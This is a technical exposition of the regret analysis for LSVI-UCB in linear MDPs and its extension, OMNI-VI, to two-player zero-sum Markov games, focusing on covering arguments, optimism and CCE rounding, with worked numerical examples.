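If V_{h+1} were fixed in advance, each η_τ would have mean zero given the past, and the errors would largely cancel. But V_{h+1} comes from regressions on steps h + 1 to H, whose data include the same next states s_{h+1}^τ and the actions the agent took there. The errors then need not have mean zero, as *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) points out.

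If the function can depend on the data in any way, the bias can be almost as large as possible. Suppose the agent sees 100 next states, drawn uniformly from a million. The function that equals 1 on those states and 0 elsewhere has a sample average of 1, but its true expectation is at most 0.0001. So no useful guarantee can hold for all functions at once, and the proof must use the fact that LSVI-UCB only produces functions of a particular form.

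In LSVI-UCB the bias probably runs the other way. The bonus is smaller in states like those the agent has visited, so V_{h+1} tends to be lower on the stored next states than on fresh ones. The regression would then underestimate future value, which is dangerous because the algorithm relies on overestimates.

### The inequality for a fixed function

The errors enter the regression through the vector Z = Σ_τ φ_h^τ η_τ. They change the fitted value at a feature vector φ by φᵀΛ⁻¹Z. Writing ‖x‖_{Λ⁻¹} for √(xᵀΛ⁻¹x), the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

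|φᵀΛ⁻¹Z| ≤ ‖Z‖_{Λ⁻¹} · √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ).

The last factor, which we can call the width at φ, is the bonus without its multiplier β. A single bound on ‖Z‖_{Λ⁻¹} therefore limits the effect of the noise at every state and action, and β has to be at least as large as that bound.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proved such a bound for linear bandits. Suppose that each error has mean zero given the past and that the agent picks each feature vector before seeing the error that goes with it. Suppose also that the errors are σ-sub-Gaussian, meaning that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, after any number k of observations,

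‖Z‖²_{Λ⁻¹} ≤ 2σ² log[ √(det Λ / det λI) / δ ] ≤ 2σ² [ (d/2) log((k + λ)/λ) + log(1/δ) ].

The second inequality holds because no eigenvalue of Λ exceeds k + λ. The bound is called self-normalised because it scales the sum Z by a matrix built from the same features. With one feature that always equals 1 and λ = 1, the bound limits the sum of k errors to σ√((k + 1)(log(k + 1) + 2 log(1/δ))). This limit grows like √k, as a random walk does, with an extra logarithmic factor because the bound holds at all times.

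To see where the d comes from, take σ = 1. For any fixed vector x, the sub-Gaussian assumption implies that

exp( x·Z − ½ Σ_τ (x·φ_τ)² )

has expected value at most 1. The most informative x depends on Z, so nobody can choose it beforehand. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues instead average the expression over random x from a normal distribution with covariance I/λ. The average still has expected value at most 1, and working out the integral turns it into

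√(det λI / det Λ) · exp( ½ ‖Z‖²_{Λ⁻¹} ).

A non-negative quantity with mean at most 1 exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ, and rearranging gives the inequality. Applying the same argument at the first time the bound fails shows that the inequality holds at all times simultaneously. The average covers all directions in d-dimensional space without a union bound, but it adds the term (d/2) log((k + λ)/λ).

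For a fixed V with values between 0 and H, the errors lie between −H and H, so the inequality applies with σ = H.

### From one function to a whole class

Jin and colleagues' Lemma D.4 extends the inequality to every function in a class 𝒱 simultaneously. Let N_ε be the covering number of 𝒱, where the distance between two functions is their largest difference at any state. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every V in 𝒱 satisfies

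‖Z(V)‖²_{Λ⁻¹} ≤ 4H² [ (d/2) log((k + λ)/λ) + log(N_ε/δ) ] + 8k²ε²/λ,

where Z(V) is the vector Z with V in place of V_{h+1}.

The proof picks a finite cover before any data arrive, so the cover's members don't depend on the data. The inequality for a fixed function therefore applies to each member. Giving each a failure probability of δ/N_ε and applying the union bound makes the inequality hold for all of them at once.

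For any V in the class, even one computed from the data, some member of the cover lies within ε of V at every state. Replacing V with that member changes each error η_τ by at most 2ε, so it changes the vector Z by at most 2kε in Euclidean norm. Since every eigenvalue of Λ is at least λ, ‖Z‖_{Λ⁻¹} changes by at most 2kε/√λ. The inequality (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b² then doubles both squared terms, which gives the factor 4H² and the rounding term 8k²ε²/λ.

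This removes the original difficulty entirely. However V_{h+1} depends on the data, the bound applies as long as V_{h+1} belongs to the class.

### Counting the functions LSVI-UCB can produce

Every value function in LSVI-UCB has the form

V(s) = min{ max_a [ w·φ(s, a) + √(φ(s, a)ᵀ G φ(s, a)) ], H },  where G = β²Λ⁻¹.

The estimated value function depends on the data only through the weight vector w, which has d entries, and the bonus matrix G, which has d² entries. Covering these parameters is therefore enough to cover the possible value functions.

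If each action's Q-value changes by at most ε, their maximum also changes by at most ε, and capping it at H cannot increase the change. Taking the maximum and capping are both non-expansions (loosely called contractions), which is why the size of the cover does not depend on the number of states or actions.

Averaging over actions with fixed weights is also a contraction. *Optimistic Actor-Critic with Parametric Policies for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses this property in a method that stores its policy separately from its value estimates. In one version, the policy is fixed before fresh data arrive, so the value function is an average of Q under a known policy, and the cover has the same form as in LSVI-UCB.

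It remains to see how the parameters affect Q. Since |√x − √y| ≤ √|x − y| for non-negative x and y, two value functions with parameters (w₁, G₁) and (w₂, G₂) differ by at most

‖w₁ − w₂‖ + √‖G₁ − G₂‖_F,

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is therefore enough to cover the weights to within ε/2 and the matrices to within ε²/4. If the weights have length at most L, the formula (1 + 2R/ε)^d for covering a ball gives Lemma D.6:

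log N_ε ≤ d log(1 + 4L/ε) + d² log(1 + 8√d β²/(λε²)).

The radius for the matrices is √d β²/λ, because no eigenvalue of G exceeds β²/λ.

The weights that describe a policy's true values have length at most 2H√d, but fitted weights can be longer when the data leave some directions poorly determined. Lemma B.2 bounds their length by L = 2H√(dk/λ). The proof uses Lemma D.1, which bounds the sum of the squared widths at the k data points that built Λ by d. This holds because the sum equals Σ_j λ_j/(λ_j + λ), where the λ_j are the d eigenvalues of Σ_τ φ_τφ_τᵀ, and each term is below 1. L grows with k, but this has little effect because the logarithm of the covering number grows only logarithmically in L.

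Jin and colleagues then set λ = 1 and ε = dH/k. The rounding term becomes 8d²H², which doesn't grow with k, and the finer cover adds only a logarithmic factor. The largest term is now 4d²H² times a logarithm, so ‖Z‖_{Λ⁻¹} is at most of order dH, up to a logarithmic factor. This bound is Lemma B.3, and it is why the theorem sets β = c·dH√ι, with ι = log(2dT/p).

The definition of β is slightly circular because a larger β makes the class of value functions bigger, and a bigger class requires a larger β. But β affects this requirement only through log β, which grows much more slowly than β, so a large enough constant c satisfies it.

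### The bound in numbers

Take d = 10, H = 10 and k = K = 10,000, with an allowed failure probability p = 0.05 and c = 1. Then ε = 0.01 and β is about 418. With natural logarithms, the terms inside the square brackets of Lemma D.4 are:

| Source | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Noise for a fixed function | (d/2) log(1 + k) | 46 |
| Cover of the weights | d log(1 + 8H√(dk)/ε) | 147 |
| Cover of the bonus matrix | d² log(1 + 8√d β²/ε²) | 2,451 |
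| Failure probability | log(2/p) | 4 |

The terms add up to about 2,649, and the bonus matrix accounts for 93% of that. Multiplying the sum by 4H² = 400, adding the rounding term of 80,000 and taking the square root gives a bound on ‖Z‖_{Λ⁻¹} of about 1,070. For a single fixed function, the bound would be about 100.

Covering only the weights would bring the total to about 197, with both main terms proportional to d. A class of purely linear functions would therefore give the same total as a fixed function, up to constants and logarithms. The higher power of d comes from the bonus the algorithm adds to encourage exploration. *Provably Efficient Offline-to-Online Value Adaptation with General Function Approximation* (2026) likewise gives a log covering number for linear MDPs of order d for the linear values and d² for the bonuses.

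The bonus matrix is symmetric, so only 55 of its 100 entries are free. Covering just those 55 would reduce the term from 2,451 to about 1,350, but the number of free entries, d(d + 1)/2, still grows like d².

The calculation also leaves out a union bound. The inequality must hold for every step h and every episode k, and the cover changes between episodes because ε depends on k. *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (2025) adapts the lemma to a setting without episodes and writes out the union bound over pairs of time indices. In this calculation, there are HK = 100,000 pairs of step and episode, which raises the last entry in the table from 4 to 15 and barely changes the total.

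In this example, c = 1 is too small. β has to cover both the noise and the bias from the ridge penalty, which adds 4H√d, or about 126. The total requirement is about 1,200, but c = 1 gives a β of only 418. With c = 3, β rises to 1,255 while the requirement rises only to about 1,240, so c = 3 is enough.

With this β, a bonus drops below the cap H only after about 15,750 effective observations in its direction, so 10,000 episodes would not be enough to bring any action's bonus below H.

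### From accurate regressions to optimism

Lemma B.4 compares the fitted values with the true values of any policy π:

w_h·φ(s, a) − Q_h^π(s, a) = P_h(V_{h+1} − V_{h+1}^π)(s, a) + Δ_h(s, a),

where |Δ_h(s, a)| is at most the bonus β√(φᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ), with φ evaluated at (s, a). The error at step h is the expected error at the next step plus a new error no larger than the bonus. Without such control, errors could multiply from step to step and grow exponentially in H. Here they only add up.

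To prove the lemma, let w_h^π be the weight vector of Q_h^π. Substituting the regression formula for w_h gives

w_h − w_h^π = Λ_h⁻¹ [ Z + Σ_τ φ_h^τ P_h(V_{h+1} − V_{h+1}^π)(s_h^τ, a_h^τ) − λw_h^π ].

The bound on Z takes care of the noise. The middle sum needs the linear transitions. In a linear MDP, the expected difference at any state and action is φ(s, a)·u, where

u = ∫ (V_{h+1} − V_{h+1}^π) dμ_h

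is the same vector for every transition. The sum is then (Λ_h − λI)u, and multiplying by Λ_h⁻¹ leaves u − λΛ_h⁻¹u. Taking the inner product of u with φ(s, a) gives the expected difference at (s, a), even if the agent has never been there. Old transitions are thus informative about new situations.

The remaining terms, −λΛ_h⁻¹u and −λΛ_h⁻¹w_h^π, are the bias from the ridge penalty. When λ = 1, each contributes at most 2H√d times the width, and together they give the 4H√d in the numerical example. This is of lower order than dH, so the noise bound still determines the size of β.

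Bounding u requires slightly more than the condition ‖μ_h(𝒮)‖ ≤ √d in the definition of a linear MDP, because signed measures can cancel over the whole state space and still be large on parts of it. Hu, Chen and Huang (2022), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, state the condition in the form the proof needs: the length of ∫V dμ_h is at most √d for every function V with values between −1 and 1.

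Optimism (Lemma B.5) follows by applying Lemma B.4 to the optimal policy and using backward induction. After the last step, the estimated and true values are both zero. If V_{h+1} ≥ V*_{h+1} in every state, the expected difference at the next step is non-negative, so the fitted value at step h falls short of Q*_h by at most Δ_h. Adding the bonus makes up this shortfall, and capping the result at H preserves the inequality because Q*_h never exceeds H. Hence Q_h ≥ Q*_h everywhere, and taking the maximum over actions gives V_h ≥ V*_h, which completes the inductive step.

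### From optimism to regret

As in the tabular case, optimism limits an episode's regret to the gap between the estimated value of the starting state and what the agent's policy really earns. Let g_h be this gap at the state the agent reaches at step h of episode k:

g_h = V_h(s_h) − V_h^{π_k}(s_h).

Applying Lemma B.4 to the agent's own policy π_k gives the recursion in Lemma B.6:

g_h ≤ g_{h+1} + ξ_{h+1} + 2β√(φ_hᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ_h).

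Here φ_h is the feature vector of the agent's state and action at step h, and ξ_{h+1} is the difference between the expected gap at the next step and the gap at the state the agent reaches. The factor 2 appears because the fitted value may already be too high by as much as the bonus, and the estimate adds the bonus to it.

Unrolling the recursion over all steps and episodes bounds the regret by the sum of the ξ terms plus 2β times the sum of the widths.

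The ξ terms have mean zero given the past, so they mostly cancel. By the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which extends Hoeffding's inequality to such sequences, their sum is at most of order H√T, up to a logarithmic factor. The dependence that complicated the regressions is not a problem here, because the algorithm computes its value estimates for episode k before that episode's transitions occur.

The widths are all positive, so they do not cancel, and the proof depends on them shrinking fast enough. In a table, one can count the visits to each entry, but with features the agent may never see the same vector twice. The elliptical potential argument, Lemma D.2, therefore uses the determinant of the Gram matrix Λ instead. Each visit to a feature vector φ adds φφᵀ to Λ, which multiplies the determinant by 1 + φᵀΛ⁻¹φ. A visit increases the determinant a lot if the direction is poorly explored and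 hardly at all if it is familiar.

After K episodes the determinant is at most (1 + K)^d, because Λ has d eigenvalues and none exceeds 1 + K. Since x ≤ 2 log(1 + x) for x between 0 and 1, the squared widths at any step h satisfy

Σ_k φ_kᵀΛ_k⁻¹φ_k ≤ 2 Σ_k log(1 + φ_kᵀΛ_k⁻¹φ_k) ≤ 2d log(1 + K),

where φ_k and Λ_k are the feature vector and the Gram matrix in episode k at that step. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this into a bound of √(2dK log(1 + K)) on the sum of the widths themselves. With ten features and 10,000 episodes, the squared widths sum to at most 184, and the average width is at most 0.14.

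Adding up the H steps and multiplying by 2β gives a regret of order

dH × H√(dK) = √(d³H⁴K) = √(d³H³T),

up to logarithms, as Theorem 3.1 states. The sum of the ξ terms is smaller.

With its explicit constants, the bound is much weaker than this expression suggests. In the example with ten features and ten steps, the bound at 10,000 episodes allows a loss of about 3,400 per episode, although no episode can earn more than 10. It becomes informative only after roughly five billion episodes, compared with 100,000 if one ignores constants and logarithms. The theorem establishes how the regret grows with d, H and T, but shouldn't be used to predict how many episodes a particular problem will take.

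### The price of the cover is a factor of √d

Suppose the targets had not depended on the data. The fixed-function inequality would then apply directly, with

‖Z‖²_{Λ⁻¹} ≤ 2H² [ (d/2) log(1 + k) + log(1/δ) ],

so a β of order H√d would be enough to cover the noise. The bias from the ridge penalty is of the same order. Nothing else in the proof would change, and the regret would be of order

H√d × H√(dK) = dH²√K = d√(H³T).

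The cover therefore increases the noise bound by a factor of √d, ignoring logarithms and constants. In the numerical example, the bound rises by a factor of nearly 11, rather than √10 ≈ 3.2, because the logarithms and constants are larger too.

Ayoub, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Value-Targeted Regression*, obtain exactly the rate d√(H³T) in a related model, the linear mixture model. Its transition distribution is Σ_j θ_jP_j, where the agent knows the d component models P_j but not the d mixing weights θ_j. After each transition, their algorithm stores the next state's value under the estimate it held at the start of that episode, and never recomputes this target. Because that estimate was fixed before the next state appeared, the errors in the targets have mean zero given the past.

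LSVI-UCB can't keep its old regression targets as an algorithm for linear mixture models can. In a linear mixture model, the unknown vector θ is the same for every value function V, so even targets from the first episode remain valid evidence about it. In a linear MDP, the regression estimates ∫V dμ_h, which is a different vector for each V, so a target computed with an outdated V is evidence about the wrong vector. Recomputing all targets with the current V solves this, but it creates the dependence that makes the covering argument necessary.

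To use a stored target in the mixture approach, the algorithm needs the expected value of V under each component model P_j. He and colleagues note that finding this value can require heavy computation or even be intractable. LSVI-UCB needs only the values of V at states that the agent has visited.

The best possible regret for linear MDPs is of order dH√T, smaller than LSVI-UCB's by a factor of √(dH). Hu and colleagues attribute the extra √H to a bonus based on the range of the values rather than their variance, and the extra √d to the cover. Later algorithms removed both factors.

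### What an extension has to preserve

Many later algorithms reuse this proof with a different function class. *A Computationally Efficient and Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear MDPs* (2026) turns Lemma D.4 into a general condition on the bonus multiplier. Apart from the scale of the values, it requires β to be at least a constant times

√(d log K + log(H·N_ε/δ)) + Kε + √d.

These terms account for the noise and the cover, for rounding, and for the ridge penalty. The paper applies the condition to three regressions, computing only a new covering number for each.

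The cover must stay small as data accumulate. *A Unifying View of Optimism in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) analyses a version of LSVI-UCB with separate weights and a separate bonus matrix for each of the A actions. The logarithm of the covering number is then of order d²A, β rises to Hd√A, and the regret becomes A√(d³H³T). One factor of √A in the regret comes from the cover, and the other comes from summing the bonuses over A Gram matrices.

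A small change to the algorithm can make the covering number much larger. Suppose an algorithm keeps the minimum of its new estimate and all earlier ones, so that its estimates never rise. As He and colleagues explain, the value function then depends on the weight vectors and matrices from every update so far. If the algorithm updates in every episode, the bound on log N_ε grows in proportion to k, so β grows like √k. The width shrinks at best like 1/√k, so the bonus, which is β times the width, never shrinks. According to *Efficient Variance-Aware Reinforcement Learning in Time-Inhomogeneous Linear MDPs* (2026), the original version of Hu and colleagues' algorithm also had a flaw in its covering argument, which they have since repaired.

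*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) addresses a similar problem for objectives that depend on how often a policy visits each state and action, such as visiting states as evenly as possible. Its algorithm for linear MDPs stores one coefficient vector for every next state in its data, so a direct cover of its value functions would grow with the data. The paper avoids this by comparing the estimates with corresponding functions that don't depend on the stored vectors, because they are defined under the true transition model, and by adjusting the bonus to the data.

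The induction that proves optimism works because the maximum is monotone. If every Q-value in a state is at least the true one, their maximum is at least the true maximum. An algorithm that combines the Q-values in some other way needs another way to show that overestimates at step h + 1 lead to overestimates at step h.

Finally, the sum of the bonuses must be small, which depends on where the data come from. The elliptical potential argument works because the agent adds to the Gram matrix the same feature vectors whose widths appear in the regret. If the regret instead involved the width at (0, 1) in every episode while the agent collected data only at (1, 0), then with λ = 1 that width would stay at 1, and the bound would grow in proportion to K.

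## Two opposed players: why the covering argument breaks and how it was repaired (2020)

LSVI-UCB gives each state a value by taking the maximum over actions. The covering argument in its proof works because small changes in Q change this maximum only slightly. Two opposed players who act at the same time need another rule, because the best action for one depends on what the other does. *Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2020) extended LSVI-UCB to such games with an algorithm called OMNI-VI ("optimistic minimax value iteration"). Its replacement for the maximum can change a lot when Q changes slightly, which breaks the covering argument, but rounding the estimates inside the algorithm repairs the proof.

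### Linear zero-sum games and the duality gap

In a two-player zero-sum Markov game, player 1 picks an action a and player 2 picks an action b in every state. Player 1 wants to maximise the reward r_h(s, a, b), and player 2 wants to minimise it. Xie and colleagues allow rewards between −1 and 1, so values lie between −H and H. They assume joint features, a single known map φ(s, a, b) that takes both actions, with

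r_h(s, a, b) = φ(s, a, b)·θ_h,  P_h(· | s, a, b) = φ(s, a, b)·μ_h(·),

and the same length limits as in a linear MDP. The Q function of every pair of policies is then linear in φ, by the same substitution into the Bellman equation. A tabular game with A actions per player is the special case d = SA².

If the players use policies π and ν, the expected total reward is V^{π,ν}. Let V^{*,ν} be the most that player 1 can earn against ν, and V^{π,*} the least that player 2 can hold π to. The value V* of the Nash equilibrium lies between them:

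V^{π,*} ≤ V* ≤ V^{*,ν}.

The duality gap, V^{*,ν} − V^{π,*}, is the sum of what the two players could gain by switching to a best response, so it is zero exactly when π and ν form a Nash equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of 1, 0 and −1, suppose player 1 always plays rock and player 2 randomises evenly. Player 1 cannot average more than 0 against player 2, so V^{*,ν} = 0. Player 2 could win every time by playing paper, so V^{π,*} = −1 and the gap is 1. If player 2 has only one action, the duality gap summed over episodes is the ordinary regret.

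### The algorithm

To bound the duality gap, OMNI-VI keeps an upper estimate V⁺ of V^{*,ν} and a lower estimate V⁻ of V^{π,*}. At the start of each episode it works backwards from h = H:

1. Compute the Gram matrix Λ_h from the features of past states and action pairs.
2. Run two ridge regressions on these features, one with targets r + V⁺_{h+1}(s′) and one with targets r + V⁻_{h+1}(s′).
3. Add the bonus β√(φᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ) to the first fit to get Q⁺_h, subtract it from the second to get Q⁻_h, and clip both to the range from −H to H.
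4. In each state s, treat Q⁺_h(s, ·, ·) and Q⁻_h(s, ·, ·) as the payoffs of a one-step game, in which player 1 maximises Q⁺ and player 2 minimises Q⁻. Find a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) σ_h(s) of this game, after rounding.
5. Set V⁺_h(s) and V⁻_h(s) to the averages of Q⁺_h and Q⁻_h under σ_h(s).

The players then draw each pair of actions in the episode jointly from σ_h(s_h). The policies evaluated in the theory, π and ν, are the two players' marginals of σ, without the correlation between their actions.

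Although the Markov game is zero-sum, the one-step game in the fourth step is general-sum, because each player uses the estimate that is optimistic from its own point of view. OMNI-VI therefore computes a CCE, which is tractable in general-sum games, unlike a Nash equilibrium. It does this only in states it has visited.

### Why the players cannot choose separately

A simpler rule would let player 1 choose its best worst-case action under Q⁺ and player 2 its best worst-case action under Q⁻, with no coordination. A game with one state and one step shows what goes wrong. Each entry gives Q⁺, then Q⁻:

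| | Player 2: b₁ | Player 2: b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: a₁** | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6, −0.6 |
| **Player 1: a₂** | 0, 0 | 0.9, −0.3 |

The players know the rewards for b₁ exactly but are uncertain about those for b₂. Under Q⁺, player 1's worst case is 0.2 with a₁ and 0 with a₂, so it plays a₁. Under Q⁻, player 2's worst case is 0.2 with b₁ and −0.3 with b₂, so it plays b₂. The upper estimate for the pair (a₁, b₂) is 0.6.

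Suppose the true rewards for b₂ are 0 with a₁ and 0.8 with a₂, which is consistent with the estimates. The upper estimate of 0.6 is above the game's Nash value of 0.16. But bounding the duality gap requires an upper bound on V^{*,ν}, and 0.6 is not one because player 1 can earn 0.8 against b₂.

The algorithm could instead set V⁺ to the value of player 1's best response under Q⁺, which is 0.9, and V⁻ to the value of player 2's best response under Q⁻, which is −0.6. These bounds are valid, but the upper one comes from (a₂, b₂), which the players do not try. They could keep playing a familiar pair while the difference between the bounds stays large.

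A CCE solves both problems. In the table, b₂ gives player 2 a lower Q⁻ than b₁ whatever player 1 does, and a₂ is player 1's best reply to b₂ under Q⁺. The only CCE is therefore (a₂, b₂), with V⁺ = 0.9 and V⁻ = −0.3. The true duality gap of this pair is 0.8, because player 1 earns 0.8 and player 2 could reduce that to 0 by switching to b₁. Under the estimates, the gap could be as large as 1.2, and all of that uncertainty concerns the pair the players are about to try.

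The general proof uses the same two properties. If Q⁺ is at least the true Q^{*,ν}, then

V⁺(s) = E_σ[Q⁺(s, a, b)] ≥ max_{a′} E_{b∼ν}[Q⁺(s, a′, b)] ≥ max_{a′} E_{b∼ν}[Q^{*,ν}(s, a′, b)] = V^{*,ν}(s).

The first inequality is the definition of a CCE, under which player 1 gains nothing by committing to an action a′ in advance. Only this kind of deviation matters here, because ν gives player 1 no recommendation to react to. The same argument with the signs reversed shows that V⁻ is at most V^{π,*}.

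V⁺ − V⁻ is the average of Q⁺ − Q⁻ under the distribution from which the players draw their actions, so it is at most the expected difference at the next step plus 4β times the average width √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) of the pairs they play. The factor is 4 instead of the 2 in LSVI-UCB because there are two estimates. The elliptical potential argument then applies unchanged.

### The value of a CCE can jump

The regressions still need uniform concentration. Q⁺ and Q⁻ have the same form as the Q-functions in LSVI-UCB, so they have a cover of the same size. This cover gives a cover of the value functions only if the step from Q to V is stable.

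If every entry of a zero-sum matrix game changes by at most ε, the game's value also changes by at most ε, because the expected payoff of every pair of mixed strategies changes by no more than that. The maximum is stable in the same way, but CCE values in general-sum games are not. Xie and colleagues prove this in their Lemma 19 with two nearby games, shown here for ε = 0.01. Player 1 maximises the first number in each entry, and player 2 minimises the second.

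| First game | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | 1.01, −1.01 | 0.01, −1 |
| **a₂** | 1, −0.01 | 0, 0 |

| Second game | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | 0.99, −0.99 | −0.01, −1 |
| **a₂** | 1, 0.01 | 0, 0 |

In the first game, player 1 gets 0.01 more from a₁ than from a₂ whatever player 2 does, and player 2 gets 0.01 more from b₁ than from b₂ whatever player 1 does. The only CCE is (a₁, b₁), with values 1.01 and −1.01. In the second game both preferences are reversed, so the only CCE is (a₂, b₂), with values 0 and 0. No entry differs by more than 0.02 between the games, but each player's value changes by more than 1.

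The jump is possible because each player's action changes its own number by only 0.01 but the other player's by 1, so a tiny change in one player's preferences can have a large effect on the other. Choosing among equilibria would not help, since each game has only one. OMNI-VI cannot rule out such games in advance, because the first number in every entry is at least as large as the second, as upper and lower estimates require.

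Such jumps break the covering argument through the rounding term 8k²ε²/λ in Jin and colleagues' Lemma D.4. If the CCE value can differ by 1 from its value at the nearest member of the cover, ε in this term becomes 1. The bound on the noise then grows in proportion to the number of episodes k, which makes it useless.

The problem occurs even when the players take turns. In a state where only player 1 moves, OMNI-VI picks the action with the largest Q⁺ and sets V⁻ to the value of Q⁻ at that action. Suppose two actions have upper estimates 1.00 and 0.99 and lower estimates −0.5 and 0.5. The algorithm picks the first, so V⁻ = −0.5. If the first upper estimate falls by 0.02, the algorithm picks the second and V⁻ jumps to 0.5. V⁺ only falls from 1.00 to 0.99, because the algorithm uses the same function, Q⁺, to choose the action and to evaluate it.

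### Rounding inside the algorithm

Although the equilibrium can jump, the old one remains nearly an equilibrium. In the second game above, (a₁, b₁) gives player 1 a payoff of 0.99, and deviating would give 1. Player 2 gets −0.99 and would get −1 by deviating, so neither player can gain more than 0.01. In general, if the payoffs of two games differ by at most ε, a CCE of one is a 2ε-approximate CCE of the other (Xie and colleagues, Lemma 4), because the payoff from following the joint policy and the payoff from deviating each change by at most ε.

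The subroutine FIND_CCE uses this fact. It relies on a finite net of Q functions, fixed before any data arrive, such that every Q⁺ or Q⁻ the algorithm can produce lies within ε of a member. The subroutine replaces Q⁺ and Q⁻ with nearby members of the net and computes a CCE of this rounded game. OMNI-VI plays that CCE and averages the original Q⁺ and Q⁻ under it.

The joint policy σ now depends only on the chosen pair of net members, so there are at most N_ε² possible policies, where N_ε is the size of the net. For each pair, the average of the rounded Q⁺ under σ is a fixed function, so the inequality for fixed functions applies, and a union bound extends it to all the pairs. The algorithm's actual V⁺ averages the unrounded Q⁺ under the same σ, so the jump disappears and V⁺ differs from one of these fixed functions by at most ε.

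Each step uses a 2ε-approximate CCE instead of an exact one. Over H steps, this loosens the bound on an episode's duality gap by at most 8Hε. With ε = 1/(KH), the bound loosens by at most 8/K per episode, or 8 over all K episodes.

β grows by a constant factor and some logarithms but is still of order dH, because squaring the size of the net only doubles its logarithm, which is still of order d². In the earlier numerical example with ten features, ten steps, 10,000 episodes and the same scale for rewards, the pair of functions and the finer net together raise the bound on the noise from about 1,070 to about 1,800.

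The net is exponentially large, but the algorithm never has to store it. A weight vector and a bonus matrix determine each Q function, so the algorithm only has to round their entries to a grid. For weight vectors of length at most 1, a grid spacing of ε/√d keeps the rounding error below ε. With d = 2 and ε = 0.1, the spacing is about 0.071, and (0.8, 0.6) rounds towards zero to about (0.778, 0.566). Rounding takes on the order of d² operations and enlarges only the logarithmic factors. Chen, Zhou and Gu (2021) state in *Almost Optimal Algorithms for Two-player Zero-Sum Linear Mixture Markov Games* that OMNI-VI needs memory exponential in d to maintain its cover, but this rounding scheme makes that unnecessary.

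Tabular games don't need rounding, because a value function there is a list of S numbers, one per state, and the proof can cover all such lists directly. The logarithm of the cover's size is proportional to S, so this doesn't work for large state spaces.

With the rounding in place, Theorem 1 of Xie and colleagues sets β = c·dH√ι, where ι = log(2dT/p), as in LSVI-UCB. With probability at least 1 − p, the duality gaps over K episodes add up to at most the order of

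√(d³H³T)·ι.

The bound does not include the number of states or actions. The running time is polynomial in d, H, K and A.

If every episode starts in the same state, the learner can find an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium in about d³H⁴/ε² episodes, as many as Jin and colleagues' bound requires for a single agent. To choose which policies to return, it can compute V⁺₁ − V⁻₁ in every episode and pick the episode where this difference is smallest. LSVI-UCB can't check its policies this way because it has no lower estimate.

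### Controlling only one player

Xie and colleagues also study a learner that controls only player 1, against an arbitrary opponent. They call this the online setting and the setting where it controls both players the offline setting, although neither uses a fixed dataset. In the online setting, the learner keeps only the upper estimate, Q⁺. In each state it solves the zero-sum matrix game with payoffs Q⁺, plays its own equilibrium strategy, and takes the game's value as V⁺.

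No rounding is needed here, because the value of a zero-sum game is stable and the single-agent cover carries over directly. The learner's shortfall relative to the Nash value, summed over episodes, is

Σ_k [V*(s_1) − V^{π_k,ν_k}(s_1)],

and Theorem 2 bounds it by the same order, √(d³H³T)·ι, whatever policies ν_k the opponent uses. The proof works because V⁺ assumes the opponent's best reply under Q⁺. It is therefore at most the average of Q⁺ under the learner's policy and whatever action the opponent actually takes, and the learner observes that action.

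This guarantee is weak against a poor opponent. If the opponent always plays rock, the learner could win every round, but the theorem guarantees a payoff of only about zero, the Nash value. A stronger benchmark is the best fixed policy in hindsight, which here always plays paper.

An adaptive opponent makes that benchmark hard to match, because each change in its policy changes the transitions and rewards that the learner faces. Liu and colleagues proved a hardness result for this problem in 2022, so *Decentralized Optimistic Hyperpolicy Mirror Descent* (2022) assumes that the learner sees the opponent's past policies. Its algorithm, DORIS, then achieves regret of order √K for general function classes. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) instead models the opponent's responses as linear in known features.

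### Linear mixture games need no cover

Chen and colleagues study the two-player version of the linear mixture model, in which only the d mixing weights are unknown. Their algorithm, Nash-UCRL, also computes a CCE from upper and lower estimates, but jumps in the CCE value don't break the proof. The algorithm can keep its old regression targets, like the single-agent algorithm of Ayoub and colleagues, so the proof needs neither a cover nor rounding.

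Nash-UCRL also gives more weight to observations whose targets have low estimated variance. Up to logarithms, its total duality gap is of order √(d²H² + dH³)·√T plus terms that do not grow with T. When d ≥ H and T ≥ d⁴H², this becomes dH√T, which matches a lower bound from Chen and colleagues. They derive the lower bound from games in which player 2's action has no effect, so the single-agent lower bound applies. They argue that the same bound holds for linear games, where OMNI-VI's guarantee is larger by a factor of √(dH).

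Nash-UCRL does not replace OMNI-VI, because neither model contains the other. For example, suppose the state is an integer that rises at each step by a Poisson-distributed amount with mean a + b, where the players' actions a and b can be any natural numbers. This is a linear mixture game with a single known component. It is not a linear game, because the mean can take infinitely many values and no finite set of distributions spans the resulting Poisson distributions. Conversely, treating a tabular game as a linear mixture requires d = S²A², which gives a much worse bound than tabular algorithms achieve.

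Nash-UCRL also has to average V⁺ over all possible next states, each with its own CCE. Chen and colleagues show that the running time is polynomial for features of a special product form, if an oracle supplies the averages. *Learning Two-Player Markov Games* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) extends the approach based on upper and lower bounds to kernel methods, where the feature space may have infinitely many dimensions.

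### General function classes

The CCE approach depends on a property that Jin, Liu and Yu (2021), in *The Power of Exploiter*, call optimistic closure. A function class has this property if it contains the pointwise maximum, over state-action pairs, of all the Q functions consistent with the data. In linear games, the bonus provides a suitable upper estimate, but many other function classes lack optimistic closure.

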